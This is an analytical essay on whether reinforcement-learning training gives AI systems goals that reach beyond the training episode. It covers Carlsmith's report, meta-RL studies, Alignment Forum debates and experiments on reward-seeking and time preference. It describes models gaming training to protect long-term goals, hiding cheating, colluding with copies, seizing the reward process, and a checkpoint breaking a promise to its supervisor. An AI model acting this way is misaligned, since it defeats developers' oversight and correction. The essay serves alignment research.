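Developers sometimes deliberately train on a return that covers several episodes. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) did this to teach a network to learn new tasks quickly. It grouped episodes into trials and kept the task, such as a maze with a fixed layout and target, the same throughout each trial. Each episode began from a fresh starting position, and the network received a signal when an episode ended, but it kept its memory until the end of the trial. The return was the sum of discounted rewards over the whole trial.

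The best strategy in the maze is to explore efficiently in the first episode and then go straight to the target in later ones. The return that Duan and colleagues used rewards an agent for gathering information that is useful only in the next episode, whereas training on the return of each episode alone would not.

They also tested the method on slot machines, where each episode is a single pull. With 50 machines and 100 pulls, random choices earned 49.8 on average, and always choosing the machine with the best record earned 78.0. The trained network earned 84.9, close to the 85.2 earned by the Gittins index, a method designed for such problems. The network's advantage over the best-record strategy was smaller with fewer machines.

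Researchers have since trained language models in the same way. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a 4-billion-parameter model up to three attempts at each task. After each failure, the model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong and could read its earlier attempts and reflections before trying again. One discount factor applied within each attempt and another, 0.6 by default, between attempts. If only the third attempt succeeded, actions in the second were credited with 0.6 of the third attempt's return and actions in the first with 0.36. The training also rewarded each reflection according to the result of the next attempt.

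The table compares this model with the strongest baseline, the same model trained on single attempts. It gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two or three attempts.

| Task | Training on single attempts | Training across three attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 41.6, 43.6, 44.1 | 42.4, 52.0, 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0, 54.9, 55.1 | 44.1, 66.4, 74.4 |
| Webshop (simulated online shopping) | 73.4, 74.6, 75.2 | 67.8, 84.4, 89.1 |

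On Minesweeper and Webshop, the model trained across attempts did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as expected if it gave up some early success to learn about the task. But the two models also differed in their training data. Both saw 24 attempts per update, but only a third of these were first attempts for the model trained across three attempts, so it had less practice at solving tasks immediately.

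The discount between attempts also affected results. A value of 0.6 worked well on Sokoban and Webshop, while Minesweeper benefited from 0.9. Here, γ between attempts sets the horizon only because the return already extends beyond a single attempt.

*MAGE* (2026) also trains a language model over a sequence of episodes with memory carried between them, and bases its training signal on the reward in the final episode. In a similar example from Carlsmith's report, developers have 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft and keep the one that does best in the last game. An agent that could sacrifice the first 99 games to win the last would have an advantage, even though each game looks like a separate episode.

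### Ordinary language-model training

Selection, shared environments and feedback from users could all extend the incentivized episode in ordinary language-model training.

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and choose among them by their test scores. If they train on one-hour tasks but keep the checkpoint that does best on week-long projects, they select for effects up to a week away, even though the return covers only an hour. This pressure is probably weak. Choosing the best of 16 checkpoints is equivalent to four yes-or-no choices, whereas the main training process may make thousands of updates. Carlsmith considers such outer layers of selection, including researchers keeping whichever algorithms work best, generally much weaker than gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. The results from population-based training also support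 this view, since cooperation appeared only when selection was frequent and the population large.

Several tasks may also share an environment, as when a coding agent works repeatedly in the same files, so one task can leave behind tools or errors that affect the next. This alone does not push a policy-gradient method to plan across tasks. A run that starts with good tools gets a higher reward whatever it does, and this advantage cancels on average, like the bonus in Carlsmith's daily example. It no longer cancels if developers score the first task by testing the files after the fifth, because the first task's reward then depends on everything that has happened since. The same is true if the program bootstraps from one task into the next.

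When developers train on deployed use, a model's outputs can have later effects by changing what users do. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), which is about evaluation, treats a deployed model and its users as a system in which each affects the other. It cites experiments in which people changed their prompts to get better answers and became less willing to use a model after seeing it make mistakes. If training rewards a chatbot only for a user's rating of each conversation, the incentivized episode probably ends with the rating, but it lasts at least a week if the reward includes whether the user comes back the next week.

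Some effects of deployment don't appear in small trials. Bell and colleagues imagine a company that tests careful and aggressive driving in its autonomous cars on randomly chosen days. Other drivers cannot tell which style a car is using, so careful driving looks good. Once careful cars are common, drivers learn that these cars avoid risks and cut in front of them more often. This happens only because drivers know the policy, so it would not show up in a comparison between days.

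None of the works described here provides evidence that these features have extended a language model's incentivized episode. Krueger and colleagues used very small programs, and Jiang and colleagues and *MAGE* deliberately included later episodes in the objective. The experiments establish that training can reward effects across a declared boundary, but not that choosing checkpoints, sharing files or learning from users has taught any language model to sacrifice reward in one episode for more in another.

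### Is the incentivized episode well defined?

Carlsmith defined the incentivized episode as the span beyond which training does not directly pressure a model to care about consequences. A commenter on Carlsmith's post argued that this concept is confused, and that the only such span is the whole training run. Developers can know which events cause the updates without knowing what the updates teach the model. The commenter proposed calling the span the "incentivizing episode" instead.

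In the commenter's example, training rewards whatever behaviour best indicates concern for the distant future. With good enough tools for reading a network's internals, developers could even reward the patterns that constitute such concern. Training would push the model towards a goal that extends for years, even if all the evidence behind the updates came from a ten-minute episode. Similarly, pressure that keeps a number small also keeps its square small, even if nobody measures the square.

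Carlsmith concedes part of this in his report. A long-term goal could earn more reward within a short episode, perhaps because it is simpler and leaves more of the network's capacity for the task. A company might also reward actions immediately because they seem good for its long-term profit. Carlsmith accepts that in these cases it is natural to say that training directly pressures the model towards the longer-term goal. He still calls such goals "beyond-episode" because the training updates do not depend on what happens after the episode.

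Carlsmith also excludes predictions from his definition of the incentivized episode. If a supervisor could predict an action's results perfectly, rewarding the prediction would produce the same updates as waiting for the results, but he counts only consequences that have occurred by the time of the update. Under that rule, MONA's incentivized episode lasts one step, even though the overseer's approval is a judgement about the long term. He acknowledges that a precise definition is difficult and that the incentivized episode is harder to measure than the intuitive one.

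Another reader suggested defining an episode as everything through which an agent's actions affect its reward. An episode would then cover a region of space as well as a stretch of time. For BoMAI, the boxed agent of Cohen and colleagues, it would include the sealed room and the operator until the operator leaves.

Both this suggestion and Carlsmith's emphasis on causal influence need a further condition. In the daily example, a gift of 10 affects the next day's reward and therefore the next day's update. But a plain policy-gradient program still learns to take, because it credits the 10 to the next day's action and never to the gift. A later event extends the incentivized episode only if training credits that event, through the return or through selection, to the behaviour that caused it.

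With that condition, the distinction between intuitive and incentivized episodes still holds, and developers can apply it by tracing how training assigns credit. But the objection does refute the claim that training by definition exerts no direct pressure towards longer-term goals. A short incentivized episode limits which outcomes can affect the updates, but not which goals the updates can favour.

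Developers can also test the boundary by adding a choice like the one in Krueger and colleagues' game to a training environment and checking whether the system learns to give up reward before the boundary for more after it. If it does so reliably, and chance or some other benefit doesn't explain it, the boundary has failed. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret. Krueger and colleagues note that a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because it lacks the ability, has had too little training or is unlucky. They kept their own tests very simple for this reason, and a language model in a complicated environment could miss an opportunity that a one-number policy would find.

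## How far ahead the trained system's own goals reach

Suppose a developer trains an agent to collect gold coins in ten-minute episodes. The agent could end up with the goal of getting as many coins as possible within ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time. Carlsmith, who also uses a gold-coin example, notes that both goals may earn the same reward if the agent does not know that other episodes exist, or if it seldom has the chance to trade coins now for coins later. The agent's goals may therefore extend beyond ten minutes even if the incentivized episode (the span of consequences to which the updates respond) ends there.

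### Four ways a goal could generalize

Suppose the coins lie in mazes. Each training episode is one maze and lasts ten steps of a minute each, and γ is 0.9 per step. After training, the developer puts the agent in its last minute and offers a trade, in which it gives up one coin now for three coins later. The answer depends on how the goal generalized:

- The goal stops at the boundary, so coins after the tenth minute are worth nothing.
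- The goal continues past the boundary with the discount that applied inside the episode.
- The goal ignores time, and a coin next year is worth as much as a coin now.
- The goal follows the task's own end. The agent wants the coins in this maze, however long that takes, and has no interest in other mazes.

| What the agent wants | 3 coins in 5 minutes, same maze | 3 coins in an hour, same maze | 3 coins in 5 minutes, another maze |
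| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coins before the boundary | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Coins at any time, discounted by 0.9 a minute | Accepts (worth 1.77) | Refuses (worth 0.005) | Accepts (worth 1.77) |
| Coins at any time, undiscounted | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| The coins in this maze | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |

Each row is different, so an agent's answers to these three offers would identify its goal if it answered according to that goal. But if the maze resets after ten minutes, no such offer comes up in training, and the reward does not distinguish the four agents.

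The fourth kind of goal fits many of the tasks people give to language models. Carlsmith's example is a model with five minutes to solve a maths problem. "Solve the problem I've been given" is a natural goal for it to learn, and the model may still care about the solution after the five minutes are up. A goal can also have no time horizon, as when a model wants its reply to be honest but doesn't care about anything the reply causes. Carlsmith counts this as a within-episode goal, although the model may have no notion of an episode.

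### Would training remove a far-sighted goal?

Safety researchers have disagreed on the AI Alignment Forum about how far ahead a trained system's goals reach. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes a question-answering system that learns from a random sample of the questions it is asked. The system writes each prediction into isolated storage. If chance then selects the question for training, no person sees the prediction, and a program compares it with an answer that someone produced independently. The prediction therefore can't influence the answer it is compared with. Among the unsolved problems, Dai listed the possibility that the system might end up with a goal other than minimizing its error in the current episode alone.

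A commenter, Ofer, described a learning algorithm that randomizes all of a model's parameters whenever the model fails an episode's task and otherwise leaves them unchanged. After a long run, the surviving model will be one that succeeds episode after episode, so the algorithm favours behaviour that helps in future episodes. Dai replied that gradient descent shouldn't do this, because the gradient for a single episode leads away from parameters that do worse in that episode to do better in later ones.

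Evan Hubinger, co-author of the button puzzles, then distinguished two causes of far-sightedness. Selection among copies, as in population-based training, explicitly rewards performance across episodes. Without such selection, training might still produce far-sighted agents if they are simpler or easier to find. Dai doubted the second cause because a network probably has parameters that control how far ahead it looks, and gradient descent should keep adjusting them until the agent is fully myopic.

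Hubinger answered that the discount factor applies between steps of an episode but not between episodes. If an agent's actions in one episode can affect later ones, as they can in the real world, he thought the agent would naturally generalize by using something like its discount factor past the artificial boundary. Dai asked why developers could not also set the discount factor, γ, to 0. But he added that a system's goals could go wrong in so many other ways that a general solution was probably better than blocking each failure separately.

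Whether Dai's argument works depends on how much reward the agent loses in training by being far-sighted. Let w be the weight the agent gives to a coin after the episode ends, compared with a coin now. The agent will give up 1 coin for K coins in the next episode when w × K is above 1. Doing so lowers the current episode's return, so policy-gradient updates make it less likely. Suppose no offer in training is better than 3 coins for 1. An agent with w = 0.3 refuses them all, just like an agent with w = 0, but after training it would still give up 1 coin for 10. (An agent that chooses with some randomness will occasionally accept, and the lost reward pushes w down a little further.) If nothing done in one episode can affect the next, there are no offers, and w can have any value.

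Dai's suggestion of γ = 0 has the same weakness. A one-step episode has no later rewards to discount, so the updates are identical at every γ. In a longer episode, γ = 0 penalizes an agent for giving up reward at one step to gain more at the next, and the agent learns to refuse such trades, but it learns this only from the trades it encounters.

Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, told Dai that most learning algorithms in use converge, at least roughly, on the best reward per episode. That answers the worry that an algorithm might secretly optimize across episodes, but it doesn't determine which goal the trained system learns when two goals would both achieve the best reward per episode.

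### What an undiscounted episode teaches

Hubinger's guess assumes that the agent has learned a discount it can keep using. Language models are mostly trained with γ = 1, and for those models, applying the same discount past the end of the episode is the same as ignoring time.

Training with γ below 1 at least gives an agent practice in valuing later outcomes less. In the maze with γ = 0.9, an agent that treats all ten minutes alike will wait eight minutes for 2 coins instead of taking 1 now. After discounting, the 2 coins are worth only 0.86, so the updates discourage waiting. With γ = 1, waiting is correct, and nothing in training teaches the agent that a later coin counts for less. A mild discount barely teaches this either. With γ = 0.999 and episodes of 100 steps, the last reward still has 91% of the weight of the first, so an agent that ignores time chooses wrongly only when the later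 reward is larger by less than about 10%.

A language model does get practice working within one kind of limit, a budget of tokens or turns. Carlsmith distinguishes such "model time" from calendar time. A personal assistant might learn to complete a task within 100 clicks and keystrokes, or a game-playing agent within a number of simulated steps. None of these limits corresponds to a fixed number of hours. For example, a model's token count is the same whether a user replies after ten seconds or three days.

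The incentivized episode ends at a point in calendar time, because it depends on when the last relevant update happens. A goal limited to 2,000 tokens could therefore extend well beyond it. Carlsmith thinks uncertainty about whether a goal's limit is in tokens or calendar time makes beyond-episode goals more likely, since only a calendar-time limit would keep a goal inside the episode. He worries that his emphasis on episodes makes them look like a more natural unit for a model's motives than they are.

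### Two sources of beyond-episode goals

Carlsmith gives two accounts of how beyond-episode goals arise. Both involve training-gaming (aiming for a high reward because one understands how training works) and situational awareness (here, a model's knowledge that it is a model in training).

On the first account, the goal arises independently of training-gaming and leads to it only later. The coin collector learns "get coins over all time" while it knows nothing about training. Once it understands its situation, it works out that it will get the most coins by surviving training unmodified, so it starts to perform well for that purpose. The goal may also come after situational awareness. A model trained as a scientist might understand training without acting on that knowledge, and only later form the goal of understanding as much about the universe as it can.

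The main reason to expect long-term goals is that goals have no time limits by default. Making a model indifferent to everything after a certain point takes extra work, and developers may not know how to do it. Carlsmith also considers whether a model could start with a tangle of habits and impulses that favour coins, reflect on them, and decide that it really wants coins for all time. Some people have reached very long-term goals in this way by studying ethics. He puts little weight on the comparison, because many people never reflect so systematically, most work doesn't seem to need it, and people who do reflect often still choose short-term goals.

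Training updates don't push the model towards goals that reach beyond the episode, and they penalize such goals whenever they reduce reward. This is the main reason to doubt that the model will have them. Suppose a model with five minutes to solve a maths problem instead writes a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century, because it calculates that this gives a better chance of an eventual solution. It gets no reward for the problem, and training makes the letter less likely.

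Developers can use this deliberately by offering the model coins later for coins now, before it has situational awareness, and training against accepting. The arithmetic of the weight w suggests making some offers very generous, since an agent that refuses 3 later coins for 1 now may still accept 1,000. The method is much less reliable after the model understands its situation. A model that wants coins for all time might then refuse every offer to keep training from changing its goal, and its refusals would look the same as those of a model that wants coins only now.

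On the second account, training extends the goal's time horizon because a goal that reaches further ahead earns more reward. Carlsmith imagines a model trained to help honestly with science that has instead learned to satisfy its own curiosity within the episode. The model understands its situation, and its curiosity earns less than the maximum reward. Training could fix this by giving the model the goal its developers intended, or by making it want reward. It could also make the model want to satisfy its curiosity far into the future, which would give it a reason to perform well now and be curious later.

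Carlsmith doubts that gradient descent can turn short-term goals into long-term ones, because it makes tiny adjustments and each one has to improve the reward. Extending a model's curiosity slightly further into the future doesn't lead to training-gaming if the model still can't escape modification within that time. He compares the change to turning a man who mainly wants to spend the coming days with his family into someone devoted to the distant future by slightly adjusting the connections in his brain. But he does not rule it out, because networks have an enormous number of parameters and people have been wrong before about what small improvements can reach, as when they argued that eyes could not evolve.

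The two accounts differ on how much developers should worry about dangerous goals that rarely arise by chance. If long-term goals arise by themselves, developers need to worry only to the extent that ambitious goals are common among those that training happens to produce. If training lengthens a model's goals because this improves performance, it could produce a rare kind of goal simply because that kind performs well. Not every such goal is dangerous. A model that wanted its developers to get pay rises might perform well in training for that reason, without seeking power for itself.

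### Training for long tasks

Developers increasingly want models that can work for days or weeks. Carlsmith considers two ways to train them. The first is to make the episodes longer. If episodes last a month, training penalizes a model for ignoring the effects of its actions up to a month later. A model whose only goal is reward within the episode could then have reason to join an attempt to seize control of the reward process, provided the attempt would increase its reward within the month. Its behaviour would look more like that of a system with long-term goals, although its goal would still extend only to the end of the episode.

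No training process on Earth can penalize a model for neglecting outcomes five trillion years away, so the basic argument against beyond-episode goals applies equally to five-minute and month-long episodes. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on them will have more practice in reasoning about long-term consequences and will predict them better, and both help in pursuing a long-term goal. He also has what he calls a very hazy intuition that a model that already cares about outcomes within a year is more likely to go on to care about the indefinite future than one that cares only about the next five minutes. He could not find a justification for it. For instance, a five-minute limit does not seem any simpler to represent than a month-long one.

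The second way is to reward short stretches of work according to how well they seem to serve a distant outcome. A company that wants a model to maximize next year's profit can't run many year-long episodes, but a manager can judge after a day whether the model's work is likely to raise the profit. If the model comes to care about the profit itself, its developers have given it a beyond-episode goal on purpose. (It might instead learn to please the manager.)

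Carlsmith has two worries about this method. First, the length of the episode no longer limits how far ahead the model learns to think, since a manager can judge today's work by its likely effects in ten years. Second, judgements are noisier than results. The manager may see that a plan should make the company successful in three years but miss the harm it would do to others, which a reward based on what actually happened over those years could have taken into account. Training then can't easily distinguish the intended long-term goal from a worse one. He also suggests that developers may avoid the problem by building agents out of models trained on short tasks and giving them the long-term goal in their instructions.

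### Reward in this episode or in all of them

A model might also come to want reward itself. Its horizon would then depend on which reward it wants. It could want the reward for the current episode, which reinforces its current actions, or the reward for every episode of every copy that shares its weights.

A system whose goals end with the episode is probably easier to control than one whose goals extend beyond it. It loses nothing if developers decide not to release it, so it has little reason to hide its goals, and an honest test would probably expose them. To take over, it would have to succeed within one episode or strike deals with copies that have different interests. A system with longer-term goals has a reason to evade detection, cooperate with its copies and protect its goals from training.

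Training can discourage a model from caring about all episodes when episodes affect one another. Suppose that after a task, developers run a separate episode in which a model must report honestly whether it cheated. A model that cares about all episodes may conceal the cheating so that developers won't fix the flaw it exploited, which lowers its score on the report. Similarly, suppose a coding agent can help a copy that shares its files, which lowers the helper's reward by 0.2 and raises the copy's by 0.5. If developers reward each agent only for its own part of the project, the updates discourage helping. If they give both agents the combined reward, helping raises it by 0.3 and the updates encourage it, but then the incentivized episode covers both agents' work.

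In isolated episodes, neither situation arises, and a model that wants reward everywhere behaves like one that wants it only in the current episode. Much current training on tasks with checkable answers is isolated in this way. A model could keep a wider goal through such training without trying to hide it, and models may even start with one. The text they learn from before reinforcement learning tends to refer to an AI system as a single entity with one name, and developers often train a stable character that all copies share. "My reward" could then mean the reward of everything with that name.

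Other considerations favour the narrower goal of reward in the current episode only. Thinking about other episodes takes effort and doesn't improve the current score. Since the two goals differ only in scope, a small change to the weights may turn the wider goal into the narrower one, and training may make that change before the model learns to protect its goal. Extra reward for other copies is also easy to obtain during training, so a model that wants it is more tempted to reveal its goal than one that wants, say, paperclips. But the goal could also easily drift from narrower to wider. A released model that leaves notes for later copies might gradually come to identify with them, after most testing has finished. Developers' tests could also favour the wider goal, since a model that wants to reach release will try to pass them.

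A 2026 estimate for near-future models puts a 55% probability on a reward-seeker caring only about the current episode and 45% on it caring about other episodes too. The 45% consists of 25% for models that protect this goal during training and 20% for models that don't. These percentages assume the model is a reward-seeker and don't measure how likely that is. They are based on the judgements that near-future models will be poor at protecting their goals, that a model's idea of itself is easy to change, and that some training episodes will affect one another.

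### Evidence that models follow the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In one example, a late training checkpoint answered 4 when it was asked for a random odd number and the request came with a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even ones.

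A single case like this could have many explanations, so the researchers ran a more controlled test. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents described graders that reward one style of code and an authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, that prefers the opposite style. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The "grader gap" is the rate at which the first copy used the first style minus the rate at which the second copy did. It is large and positive if the model follows the graders' preference over the authority's.

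Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed small. They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the paper on the same experiments, reports that the late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had taught it that graders reward finishing the task, and 9% if they had taught it that graders reward honesty. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, by similar amounts.

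The researchers checked the method on a model that another group had trained to cheat for reward. Its grader gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second model, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly, changed much less.

These results are evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about reward, but they don't show how far ahead its goals reach. A model that wants reward only now and one that performs well to avoid modification would both follow the grader. Højmark and colleagues state that their definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that uses it to protect another goal.

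### Time preferences measured with money

Several groups have asked language models to choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later, as psychologists do with people. The results vary widely. *LLM economicus?* (2024) used 217 questions with sums up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years. Every model it tested discounted later money more steeply than people do.

Two years later, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found the opposite. They fitted a hyperbolic discount function, which divides the value of a sum by 1 + kd when it is delayed by d. The models' k was below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people, so the models discounted three to eight times less steeply. If d is in days, as is usual for the questionnaire they used, a sum loses half its value after about 77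 days for people and roughly eight to twenty months for the models. Asking the models to reason step by step made a 4-billion-parameter model more impatient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

*EconEvals* (2025) tested 16 larger models with a choice between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. It asked each question 20 times and fitted an annual interest rate to each model's answers. The rates ran from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A delayed sum loses half its value after about 18 years at the lowest rate and about 6 years at the highest. Most models answered fairly consistently, and newer ones more so. Adding a user's name to the question made no significant difference, and differences between models accounted for 97.9% of the variation in that test.

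The delay at which money loses half its value is roughly 8 to 20 months in one study and 6 to 18 years in *EconEvals*. The results differ partly because the studies tested different models and partly because they asked the question differently. *EconEvals* told the model that it was choosing for a user, and the resulting discount rates are close to the interest rates a person could earn or pay on real money. A model can give such answers because it knows about interest rates, so they needn't reflect any goals of its own for the distant future.

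*Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted exponential and hyperbolic discount curves to models' choices and found that the hyperbolic fit improved as models got larger, with a close fit for GPT-4o. The hyperbolic shape alone doesn't support the paper's conclusion that larger models place considerable weight on future value, because a hyperbolic curve can be steep. With k = 1 per month, a sum 60 months away keeps under 2% of its value, whereas with exponential discounting at 5% a year it keeps 78%. The analysis also left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to give a curve.

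Models often discount future rewards inconsistently. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models a choice between various sums today and $25, $55 or $85 later, and measured how often they waited. For most models, including several that reason before they answer, how often they waited did not vary with the delay and the size of the extra payment as consistent discounting would predict.

Instructions can also override any time preference a model has. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, asked 12 models to choose between small sums, such as 20 cents in one week or in four. They then used a one-sentence instruction to make each model future-oriented or present-oriented, and compared the discount factors implied by its answers, which could differ by at most 0.33. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that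 maximum. GPT-4o sometimes shifted in the opposite direction from the instruction, and other models gave the same answer every time or answered seemingly at random. The two models that followed the instruction also chose patiently when told to act as an AI, and impatiently when told to imagine living through a national disaster.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether models respect a deadline. Their 960 prompts offered $20,000 in six months or a sum between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the six-month option could pay out in time. The small model they studied in most detail, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, still chose the ten-year option 47–53% of the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. Of the 29 other models, only leading commercial ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models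 answered correctly 95–100% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that broke down at longer deadlines. Without a deadline, the Qwen model's preference had stayed stable when the options were swapped, so a stable preference for later money did not mean that the model could plan within a time limit.

The same group also studied the Qwen model's internal activity. Prompts that mentioned different time spans, from seconds to centuries, produced activity that formed ordered clusters. Adding a fixed pattern to the activity in one of the model's middle layers raised the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4, and adding it more strongly made the text worse. Such measurements may one day help check a system's horizon without relying on its answers. But these results come from one small model and mostly one kind of financial choice, and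 the same layers also carried information unrelated to time.

In the money experiments, the model never receives the $100 or gives anything up, and its reward in training would depend on whether the answer was a good one. A model that cares about nothing after its reply can still recommend waiting five years if training rewarded that kind of reply, and a model with very long-term goals can recommend taking the cash. The choices are therefore weak evidence for either short or long goal horizons, even where they are consistent.

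### Giving up reward now for more later

A better test would require the model to give up reward now to get more later. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes adapting the game of Krueger and colleagues, in which cooperating lowers the present reward and raises the reward at the next step. Unlike their one-number policies, a language model has been trained on a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma and may repeat what people say about it. The post mentions a carefully chosen invented language as one possible approach, which could make it harder for the model to recognise the game.

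Suppose a model is asked to choose at random between two replies that both begin with a harmless word, but one ends with an insult. If it picks the other reply more often than chance, it may be looking ahead, or it may be imitating a speaker who never insults anyone. Such a speaker rarely starts a sentence that leads to an insult, so a model trained only to predict the next word would show the same preference when imitating them. The designer has to know how the model was trained before treating the choice as evidence of planning.

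The method of Højmark and colleagues could be adapted to test the horizon directly. Researchers could use documents to teach one copy of a model that the current grader rewards short answers but next month's retraining will favour copies that wrote long ones, and teach another copy the reverse. A model whose goal is reward only in the current episode should follow the current grader in both cases. A model whose goal is to influence later training might give up reward now. If it did so reliably, and hadn't misunderstood the documents, that would be evidence of a goal that reaches past the episode. If it didn't, it might lack such a goal, or it might give later reward too little weight to sacrifice current reward for it.
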